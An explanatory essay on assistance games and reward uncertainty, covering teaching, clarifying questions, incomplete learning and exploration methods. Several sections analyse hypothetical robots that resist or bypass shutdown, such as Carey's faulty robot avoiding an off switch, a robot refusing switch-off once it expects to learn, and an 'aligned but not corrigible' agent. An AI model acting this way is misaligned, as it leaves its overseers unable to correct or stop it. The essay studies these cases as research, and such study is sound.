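At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples would earn the person 1.02, while one of each earns 1. Making one of each gives up 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, which scores 50 instead of 45.9. The robot's responses are still the best ones when the person behaves this way, so neither player has a reason to change.

Averaging over all values of θ shows how much teaching adds:

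| What the robot learns from | Human's score | Robot's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert working alone | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| A person who is teaching | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Being told θ exactly | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

With the teacher's help, the robot scores almost as well as it would if it knew θ perfectly. The robot has only three options, so a signal with three values can carry nearly all the information it needs.

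Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, then the robot starts from a random position and acts alone. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to certain points on the grid. The robot infers the value of each point with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes the human is more likely to choose behaviour with a higher reward.

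The simulated expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. The simulated teacher worked out what a robot that knew θ would do on average, and chose a path that resembled that behaviour while still collecting reward. On one map with two good areas, it visited both. The experiment used 500 randomly chosen values of θ, with either three or ten points on the map. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors, the difference between its predicted behaviour and the right behaviour, and the distance between its estimate of θ and the true value.

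The experiment used a simulated human, so it shows that teaching would help a robot of this kind, but not that people would do it. The robot still assumed that it was watching an ordinary demonstration. It learned more because the simulated human took the robot's method of inference into account.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected its human to be fairly good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects perfect behaviour can't tell apart the many values of θ that lead to the same ideal path. The teacher distinguishes them by departing slightly from that path.

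### Robots that expect teaching

A robot can do better still by assuming that the person is trying to inform it. Suppose somebody in the cooking example starts by making a slice of bread. Both the sandwich and the soup need bread, so a robot that thinks the person is ignoring it learns very little. But a person who wanted soup and was trying to inform the robot would have started with tomatoes, which only the soup needs, so the bread suggests that the person wants a sandwich.

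*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot without this kind of reasoning may be impossible to inform. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. One shape, an L, needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs the next block at the side.

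Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot starts out 75% sure of the L. If the person puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain of the L. If the person puts it at the side, a robot that assumes the person is working alone reasons that someone building an L would do this half the time, and someone building the other shape would always do it. The odds of the other shape double from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises its probability from 25% to only 40%. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes the L.

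Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. If the robot's initial probability for the other shape is b, that probability can rise to at most 2b / (1 + b) after one block, which is below one half whenever b is below one third. Assuming that people are more rational doesn't raise this limit, because the formula already assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

A short chain of reasoning removes the ceiling. The robot first imagines a person working alone, then a naive robot learning from that person, and then a person who anticipates how the naive robot will respond. It assumes the real person acts like the last of these. If the person wants the L, putting a block on top makes the naive robot certain of it, while putting one at the side leaves the naive robot with a 40% probability on the wrong shape. A person who anticipates this and wants the L therefore puts the block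 on top. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the other shape, and help to build it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for a class of games in which each goal ends up with its own distinguishing action. The person in these games can direct the robot to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. They also tested the method on the block-building task. The proof doesn't establish how well the method would work with people who don't think about the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have criticized this type of robot for relying too heavily on its assumptions about the user.

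However, this robot has no reason to give up reward to ask a question. To keep the calculation short, it scores each action as though it will know θ from the next step onwards, whatever it does now. Within the class this is accurate, because the person's first move reveals the goal. Outside the class, the robot would be like an agent waiting for an announcement, and would give up no reward to learn θ sooner.

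### What it takes to compute a good policy

Solving the value equation can take an enormous amount of computing. Each instruction the coordinator gives the human specifies an action for every value of θ, so the number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the number of values. In the cooking example, the person and the robot each have four possible actions (three ingredients or nothing). With two recipes, the coordinator must consider 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of human instruction and robot action at each step. With ten recipes, there are over four million.

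Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. The human knows θ, so once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each human action, it can work out which action is best for the human. It then has to search only over the robot's four actions. They prove that this doesn't change the answer, and report that it makes exact planners faster by several orders of magnitude. The method also works if the human makes mistakes, as long as the planner can calculate the probability of each human action from how good that action is for the human. In the larger games that could now be solved, the human chose actions that were worse in themselves but more informative, and the robot used the information to earn more reward.

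*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* drops the assumption that the players start with matching policies. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current θ and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. The assistant then sees the reward, so it can gradually learn what the human's actions mean. The paper measures performance by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

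The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The hard part is choosing what each human action should mean, because a person with few actions and many possible wants must use the same action for several of them.

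Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many. The human can then announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

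Most of the complexity in these algorithms is on the human's side. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms, and needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it gets. The human has to run an algorithm that plans for both players and changes its plan rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. Real users are unlikely to do this, so the guarantees are a better guide to what a human and an assistant could achieve together than to how a real product would perform.

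### Assistants that learned to find out

An agent can also learn to seek information without anybody solving the equation. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of neural networks, each made up of a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a grid of 25 squares. Only the principal's input specified which of two kinds of object to collect. Both networks received +1 for each object of the right kind that either of them collected and −1 for each of the wrong kind. They had no language and no reward for communicating.

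In the basic version, the pair received an average reward of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal working alone and 4.9 when the assistant could also see the target. The assistant contributed 1.3 of the 4.6. An assistant with no memory contributed 0.0 because it couldn't combine its observations of the principal into a belief about the target. When each of the principal's moves reduced the reward by 0.4, the assistant did most of the task and contributed 3.2, while the one without memory contributed 1.3.

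Two other versions required more effort from the assistant. In one, each agent could see only the squares next to it, and the objects were around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to travel with the principal until the principal's actions showed what it wanted, and then to collect objects alone. It gave up time to get information, as the parcel robot does when it drives past the restaurant.

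In the other, one object sat in a short L-shaped corridor, and the assistant could see the target in only half of the episodes. When it couldn't, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then stepped closer if the object was worth collecting and stayed back if it wasn't. Woodward and colleagues describe this as a question and an answer. Picking up an unidentified object would have gained or lost 1 with equal probability, so the assistant had a good reason to find out first.

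Ten people who didn't know about the research then took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while pairs of networks scored 4.6. The assistant went for the wrong fruit in 12% of the games with people. Excluding those games, people paired with the assistant did as well as the pairs of networks. The assistant could coordinate with people but sometimes misread them because it had learned the habits of one partner.

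*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but can't see the person's plan. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with ten block types, which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

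A widely used learning algorithm, PPO, did badly at this. An untrained assistant is usually wrong about where blocks go, so the clearest signal early in training is that building loses reward, and the assistant learns to do almost nothing. Even with various improvements to the training, the assistant built at most 7% of the house. One improvement rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building, an incentive it doesn't have when the reward is shared.

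AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network takes everything that has happened so far as input and outputs four things: a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these to simulate possible futures before choosing an action. The trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search turned off after training, so the network had learned from the search how to choose actions without it.

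The researchers then trained an assistant with a more realistic simulated human, which combined imitation of real players with planning. They compared it with one that predicts human actions, much as code-completion tools do, and with a version of that assistant which they had further trained to imitate an expert helper:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
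|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions to build the house with the assistance-game assistant than alone.

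The assistant in this game can only move, place a block, remove a block or wait. It can't ask a question in words, so it learns by watching and by trying things. It will dig out a foundation after the player marks the outline. If it builds a wall too high and the player removes one block, it removes the rest of the extra row itself. A misplaced block lowers the reward by 1 and removing it restores that 1, so a corrected mistake only wastes moves. If mistakes were permanent, the same equation would favour waiting and watching for longer.

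Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as θ. A second model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant's reward would then depend on the whole conversation rather than on how people rate a single reply, so a clarifying question could increase the reward by helping the assistant complete the task several messages later.

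## Why an assistant that values information may still stop asking

A clarifying question takes up some of the person's time. An assistant that weighs that time against the benefit of asking will ask less as it learns more, and eventually it will stop, even though it may still be wrong about what the person wants.

### When another question isn't worth its price

Suppose the parcel robot now makes a delivery every day to the same user, who always wants parcels in the same place. Its discount factor is 0.9, so delivering to the right place every day earns a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Nobody tells the robot whether a delivery was right. On any morning, it can ask where the parcels should go and get a truthful answer. Asking lowers its reward by 0.5.

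Let p be the robot's probability for "home", with p at least 0.5. If the robot never asks, its expected reward is 10p. If it asks, its expected reward is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so it asks only if p is below 0.95. When p is 0.6, asking raises the expected reward from 6 to 9.5. When p is 0.96, asking lowers it from 9.6 to 9.5. The comparison is the same the next morning, so a robot with p at 0.96 never asks.

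The robot can reach 96% confidence in "home" by updating correctly on the evidence. If it starts at 60% and twice overhears the user mention home, in remarks that are right 80% of the time, the odds on "home" rise from 3:2 to 6:1 and then to 24:1. In 4% of such cases the user wants the office, and the robot will drive to the house every day for as long as it operates. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots in this position should expect about 400 of them to be wrong and never ask what the user wants.

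The robot's calculation is correct. An answer would add 10 to its reward in 4% of cases, an average gain of 0.4, but asking subtracts 0.5. If that penalty accurately reflects the burden of the interruption on the user, the user should want the robot to stop asking too. Designers who think it stops too early have to dispute its probabilities, its penalty for asking or its discount factor.

If asking a question reduces the reward by c and the discount factor is γ, the robot stops asking once p reaches 1 − c(1 − γ). In this example, the threshold rises to 99.5% when γ = 0.99. It falls to 50% when there is only one delivery, so the robot never asks.

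Unreliable answers lead to the same outcome. Suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.5 and each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Starting from 60%, the robot's best plan is to keep asking until the user has named one place two more times than the other. This takes about three questions on average and leaves the robot either 96% sure of "home" or 91% sure of "office". In one case out of 17, it ends up at the wrong place permanently. This resembles the classical search problem in economics, which McMillan and Rothschild describe as one where a searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw from a distribution of opportunities, such as jobs.

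### Incomplete learning

Economists call this incomplete learning and have studied it mainly in sellers who don't know how demand for their product depends on its price. An early example is Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand. For a seller choosing from a finite set of prices, the answer is generally no. The seller might try a high price, have bad luck with the first few customers and go back to a familiar lower price, where sales reveal nothing more about demand at the high one.

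*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) covers a much wider range of decisions. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but they may not converge to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in some of these problems but not in others.

Harrison and colleagues remark that discounting is crucial to a related 1984 result by Andrew McLennan, who let the seller charge any price in a continuous range. The parcel robot's threshold suggests why. As γ approaches 1, a permanent mistake loses more and more reward compared with a single question, and the threshold approaches certainty.

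The robot can also discover its mistake from the results of its actions. If users complained about one wrong delivery in ten, a robot that had stopped asking would go to the wrong place for about ten days on average before it found out. Learning stays incomplete only if asking carries a penalty and the robot's usual actions reveal too little.

### How much there is left to learn

In a forum post on expected information gain, Cohen wrote that on-policy gain, which is what the agent expects to learn from the actions it will actually take, "goes to 0 pretty fast". Cohen cited a theorem for this, and Shah objected that it described only the limit, not how quickly the gain approaches it. Cohen conceded the point but believed that the expected gains over all time add up to a finite total.

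Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove a result of this kind in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. If an agent's initial uncertainty amounts to a finite number of bits, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the information it expects to gain must shrink to zero. The parcel robot's 60/40 uncertainty is about 0.97 bits. The robot can't expect to gain more than that in total however long it listens, so it can't expect to average a tenth of a bit a day for more than ten days. The finite total doesn't limit how long the learning takes, because the gains could come in rare bursts that get further apart.

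An agent can stop gaining information while it still has more to learn. When the robot is 96% sure, it has about 0.24 bits of uncertainty left. It could remove all of that by asking a question, but it learns nothing by driving to the house every day. Cohen and colleagues' agent avoids this by exploring, so it eventually has little to learn from any course of action, including those it rarely takes.

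Bayesian agents that don't explore in this way have no such guarantee. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) cites Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a static prior can bring its average performance up to the best possible in every computable environment with chance events. An agent with a static prior in this sense still updates it, so the result applies even to agents that plan to learn.

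In the same exchange, Cohen concluded that an agent would need to understand the true utility function well by the time it stopped gaining much information, perhaps well enough to identify the best policy. Shah thought this too strict, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly doesn't need to find the optimal schedule. The stopping calculation supports Shah up to a point, because a robot above the threshold expects to lose less from its remaining ignorance than from asking a question, but it estimates the loss from ignorance using its own probabilities.

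### When the prior or the reward model is wrong

A robot stops asking once it is confident enough, whether its confidence comes from good evidence or from a bad set of candidates. In the earlier example, the user wants parcels left with a neighbour, an option missing from the robot's prior. If the neighbour lives next door, the robot takes remarks about that address as evidence for "home", and after two of them it is 96% sure and stops asking. It calculates an expected loss of 0.4 from its remaining uncertainty, but it will actually lose the full 10.

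Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose reward function may contain a programming error. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a sign error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action whatever θ is.

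The human's advice can't correct this. Carey's robot assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is best for both values of θ, so it treats a recommendation of the safe action as a random choice, equally likely in either case. Its probabilities therefore stay at 50/50 however often the human repeats the advice. Despite this uncertainty, information about θ has no value to the robot because no answer would change what it does.

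When θ is 1, the risky action loses 50. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average score by 2.5. The score in the other cases is at most 2, so the human does worse on average with this robot than with no robot. Giving the robot the option of switching off doesn't help, because the faulty version ignores that instruction too.

A shutdown command that overrides the robot's choice helps. The human can recommend the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the command works, it will take that route. Carey considers giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes sound robots switch themselves off too, and a reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect fails if avoiding the button brings even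 a tiny gain. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and that would still work if the prior or the reward function contained serious errors.

The designers could also test the robot's model before relying on it. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey the human for an initial period, check how well its model predicts the human's instructions, and obey permanently if the model does badly. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and has a single label for both. During the test the human always asks for the good action, and the robot predicts the label correctly every time. It passes with a perfect score, then acts for itself and performs the bad action on every later step.

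Carey's examples are artificial, and the size of the losses depends on numbers chosen to make the point. But they show that the theorems about deference assume a correct model, and an incorrect model is what a designer would most want protection against.

### Behaviour with more than one explanation

A prior that includes the truth isn't enough if the robot misreads what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns the reward into actions, including biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so a robot could predict everything a person does and still not know what the person wants.

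Suppose the parcel robot thinks a user is equally likely to say what they want or to always say the opposite. A user who wants the house is then just as likely to say "office" as one who wants the office, so either answer leaves the robot's 60/40 estimate unchanged. The robot therefore has no reason to ask, even if asking doesn't reduce its reward.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are usually absurd, such as a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. A sensible reward function and its exact opposite also tend to be about equally simple. If both remain possible, every policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst any policy could do.

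To solve this, designers have to add assumptions about people that observation can't supply. They can rule out users who always say the opposite of what they mean, and nearly all designers will. The robot can then learn from answers again, but it will learn the wrong thing from any user who doesn't fit the assumption. Two sarcastic remarks would be enough to push it past the threshold where it stops asking questions.

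The robot's own help can mislead it too. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) built a system that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. If such a system moves the arm towards a cup and then treats the arm's path as evidence that the person wants the cup, it becomes more confident in its existing guess. Their system avoids this by counting only the person's joystick movements as evidence.

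### A person who is still finding out

Assistance games usually assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assisted version, the human suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the human sees the reward. The robot therefore has to learn from her suggestions while she is still learning what she likes.

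If a person already knows what she likes and suggests it most often, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss is then finite. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning and always suggests what has worked best so far. After some early bad luck with the better option, she and the robot may both settle on the worse one and never try the better one again.

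Suppose the parcel user tried the office once, on a day when the post room was closed, and has said "home" ever since. A robot that treats each remark as independent evidence that is right 80% of the time will go from 60% to 99% confidence in "home" after three remarks, even though all three stem from the same visit. Asking her directly wouldn't help, because she would truthfully say "home".

The robot can do better by giving the human something to learn from. In one of Chan and colleagues' experiments, the robot chose each turn whether to pick an option itself or let the human pick. A robot trained with a human who was still learning her preferences first picked options for her, so that she could find out how good they were. It then let her pick and watched, and finally took what seemed to be the best option every time. A robot trained with a human who already knew her preferences skipped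 the first stage.

People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. A person who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one does badly alone because she never settles on one option. But if she suggests choices to a robot, each suggestion reveals whether the last result was good. When rewards are either 0 or 1, a robot that has an accurate model of her habit can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

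### Fully updated deference

Once an assistant has learned everything it can, it has no further use for answers and loses its reason to let people overrule it. Critics of reward uncertainty call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Such an AI might well ask people about colours, but it has no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

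Suppose the office-supplies robot is sure that the person wants either only staples or only paperclips, and considers each equally likely. It can make 50 of each and score 50. If the person switches it off and works alone, they will make 60 of the item they want. The robot accepts being switched off because 60 is more than 50.

Now suppose the robot can watch the person start work and then take over. It will then know which item they want and can make 90 of it. Since 90 is more than 60, it no longer accepts being switched off. It can work this out before the person starts, so the prospect of learning is already a reason to stay on.

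If the person wants staples or paperclips, they get 90 of the item they want. But if they want rubber bands, the robot will stop them from making 60, misread whatever they do as a sign that they want staples or paperclips, and make 90 items they have no use for.

Shah wrote in reply to Cohen's post that he didn't find the objection very compelling. He thought the real difficulties were writing down a distribution over utility functions that is guaranteed to include the truth, which he took to be the point of Carey's paper, and interpreting observations correctly. Interpretation is hard because the designers have to choose the likelihood, which is the probability of each observation given each utility function. If both problems were somehow solved, Shah would be content with an agent that prevented people from shutting it down. He called such an agent "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible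 means letting people correct it or switch it off. Cohen was a little more hopeful about both problems, but added that the agent must not be able to manipulate the likelihood.

Shah seems right about where the difficulty lies, and the office-supplies robot does harm only because its prior leaves out rubber bands, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. People who want AI systems to accept correction usually want it as protection against a wrong prior or likelihood. Reward uncertainty can't provide that protection, because the agent uses the same prior and likelihood to decide how much a correction is worth.

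### When both sides have private information

In the off-switch game, the robot may not defer even if its prior is sound and the human is rational, because it also has to receive the human's decision correctly. Neth points out that the channel might be noisy, so that the robot sometimes mistakes a "yes" for a "no".

In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the booking, proposing it was worth 40.5 and booking without asking was worth 40. If Rob mishears Alice's answer with probability δ and always obeys what it hears, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41δ, which falls below 40 once δ exceeds about 1.2%. Above that rate, Rob would do better to book even after hearing "no", because obeying would lose more on average from missed good bookings than it would save by avoiding bad ones. Listening is then worth nothing to Rob, since it should book whatever it hears. This is consistent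 with Good's theorem, because Rob's expected reward falls only if it must obey the answer, not if it can listen and then ignore it.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, study a game in which human and robot each know something the other doesn't. They give the example of a robot that helps to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both of them the following reward:

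| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always lets the human decide, the human can't tell which code the robot has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The best plan overall is for the robot to run the older code without asking and defer only when it has the newer code, which raises the average to 1.75. The best robot therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares the human's goals exactly.

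If the robot could tell the human which code it had, the human would run it only when it worked, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. A robot may therefore have more reason to ask if it first explains what it has found.

If the human already knows everything the robot knows, some optimal plan has the robot always defer, and if the robot knows everything the human knows, some optimal plan has it never defer. Between these extremes, however, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less often. Allowing a limited amount of communication can have the same effect. The model covers a single decision with feedback that carries no penalty, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen with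 a real assistant.

### Planning shortcuts that remove the value of asking

Planning that accounts for how the agent's beliefs may change takes so much computation that designers usually approximate it. Two common approximations let the agent update on new evidence but assign no value to seeking it.

The simpler approach is to act on the current best estimate, update it, and repeat. Harrison and colleagues report that companies commonly set prices this way. They study a version called the myopic Bayesian policy, in which the seller charges the price that maximizes expected profit from the next customer. In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which is right from whether a customer buys at that price. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of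 two thirds expects demand of 1 − 0.5x and therefore charges exactly 1. The result doesn't change the seller's beliefs, so the seller keeps charging 1 and earns an average of 0.5 per customer indefinitely. The best price would earn about 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with other beliefs can eventually get stuck in the same way.

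A parcel robot that considers only the next delivery never gives up 0.5 reward to ask a question. If it is 60% sure what the person wants, the answer would raise that delivery's expected reward by 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would give up. A robot that counted all future deliveries would gain 3.5 by asking.

The other approximation is hindsight optimization, also known as QMDP. Like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot, the agent assumes that all its uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so giving up reward to get an answer looks like a waste. It values a situation by calculating the reward it could get if it knew θ and averaging this over its current probabilities for θ.

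With this method, the parcel robot values driving to the house today at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 and asking first at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so it drives to the house. It repeats this calculation and choice every morning, expecting 9.6 each time, although this policy is worth only 6. The short-sighted robot makes the opposite assumption about the future, but neither robot ever asks, because both count only an answer's benefit to today's delivery.

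Hindsight optimization can also make a robot wait for information that never comes. Suppose the robot has only one parcel, which it can deliver on any day, and asking a question reduces its reward by 0.15. Delivering to the house now is worth 0.6, and asking first is worth 0.85. Hindsight optimization assigns a value of 0.9 to waiting until tomorrow, because the robot expects to know θ by then. The robot therefore waits today, and it will wait again tomorrow for the same reason.

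Javdani and colleagues knew about this limitation when they chose hindsight optimization. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier account of their method, describes it as producing "a system that never tries to gather information". They argue that this suits a person steering a robot arm, because the joystick continuously supplies evidence without any effort by the robot. To gather information deliberately, the robot would have to move the arm to wherever the person's next input would best distinguish between the possible goals, even if the person was trying to go somewhere else. They also cite research suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers. The method is also fast enough to update the arm's motion 50 times a second.

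They tested it against a system that helps only once it can confidently predict a single goal. On a task in which the user picked up a bite of food with a fork, that system took an average of 29.4 seconds to make a confident prediction and helped only 31% of the time. The hindsight system immediately began turning the fork and moving it towards all the bites. Users finished faster and with less joystick input with the hindsight system, and they preferred it on this task, though not on a simpler object-grasping task.

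So hindsight optimization works well when evidence arrives anyway and the early steps are useful whatever the person wants. But even a steady stream of inputs may not be informative enough. The inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe appears whenever every good action for the person's real goal is also good for some other goal. If two bites of food lie in the same direction, for example, pushing the joystick forward is right for both. This does no harm while the fork is still far away. The robot needs better evidence by the time it has to choose between the bites, but hindsight optimization gives it no reason to seek that evidence.

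## Adding exploration or curiosity about preferences

A robot that uses hindsight optimization has no reason to seek evidence, but its designers can give it one by adding a reward bonus for learning about θ. They can also make it try actions it wouldn't otherwise choose.

The main argument for adding exploration or curiosity is that exact belief-state planning is rarely possible. The full value of a question depends on every question and answer that might follow it, and Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) call this value "intractable" in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) write in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* that practitioners seldom solve even simple bandit problems as POMDPs, because rougher methods of exploration work well and suit large neural networks. Exploration might also protect against a bad prior by keeping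 an agent asking questions after a planner would have stopped.

### Paying for information

The simplest bonus gives each action a the score

E[R(a)] + λ (H(b) − E[H(b′)]).

Here b is the agent's current probabilities over θ, and b′ is its probabilities after it sees the result of the action. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so the bracket is the expected information gain. The weight λ sets how much reward one bit is worth. For each action, the agent lists the possible results, updates on each, and averages the drop in entropy. It then adds λ times that average to the expected reward and picks the action with the highest score.

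Suppose the parcel robot can ask the user one question before it sets off, without losing any reward. It can ask where the parcel should go or what the user's favourite colour is. Ten colours are equally likely, and nothing the robot does depends on which one the user prefers.

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Home or office | 0.97 bits | 0.4 |

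A robot that maximizes only information asks about the colour. A robot that maximizes the combined score also asks about the colour if λ is above 0.17, because 3.32λ is then more than 0.4 + 0.97λ. If it can ask several questions and each one lowers its score by 0.01, it will ask about the colour whenever λ is above about 0.003.

Critics complain that a curious robot would pester people and pry, because learning personal details would often earn it a large bonus. The bonus grows with the number of possible answers and with how evenly the robot spreads its probabilities over them. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits, nearly nine times as much as the parcel's destination.

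The best defence of a bonus is that a poor planner may need one. Boutilier gives an example in which a program that looks only one question ahead never asks anything. Six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the program isn't told which two are valued highly. It can take a safe outcome worth about 0.75 or a gamble with equal chances of two neighbouring outcomes.

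A gamble on a random pair has an expected value of 0.35, so the program initially favours the safe outcome. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user values it highly, two pairs are still possible, and the better gamble has an expected value of 0.725. The program would still take the safe outcome, so the question appears to have no value. But two or three truthful answers always identify the pair. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, a program that planned the whole sequence would have an expected value of about 0.90.

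With a bonus, the short-sighted program will ask its first useful question, which carries 0.92 bits, if λ is above 0.022. Unfortunately, it will then also ask whether the safe outcome is worth more or less than 0.75, which carries a full bit but has no bearing on the decision. It can keep halving the range of possible values forever, with a net gain in reward each time, without ever making the decision.

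The parcel robot has the same problem. If it delivers every day and a question lowers its reward by 0.5, a good planner asks unless it is already 95% sure. A robot that counts only today's delivery needs a λ of about 1.57 to behave the same way. With that λ, it would give up as much as 5.2 in reward, over half of what it can earn from all its future deliveries, to learn the user's favourite colour.

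Designers can improve the bonus by counting only information about which decision is best. The colour question then earns no bonus, and Boutilier's program asks until it knows the pair, then stops. But the bonus still doesn't depend on how much the decision matters to the user. The question about the destination would provide just as many bits if the user barely minded where the parcel went.

### Acting on a sampled reward function

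Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes an agent explore without any bonus. The agent draws one value of θ at random from its current probabilities, takes the action that would be best if that value were true, updates the probabilities based on what it observes, and draws again. Its chance of choosing an action therefore equals the current probability that the action is the best one.

This works well when the agent can see its rewards, as when the paperclip robot makes two batches and observes its score. On the first batch, it makes the uninformative 50 of each only one time in nine, when it draws a θ between 4/9 and 5/9. The rest of the time it makes 90 of a single item and learns θ. Its expected total score over the two batches is about 110.9, compared with 100 for a robot that makes 50 of each twice and 112.8 for the best plan.

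But a parcel robot that uses Thompson sampling never asks a question if asking lowers its reward. It draws a θ and acts as though it knows that θ is true, so it drives straight to the place that is right under that θ. Asking would be useful only if the robot took its uncertainty about θ into account when choosing what to do.

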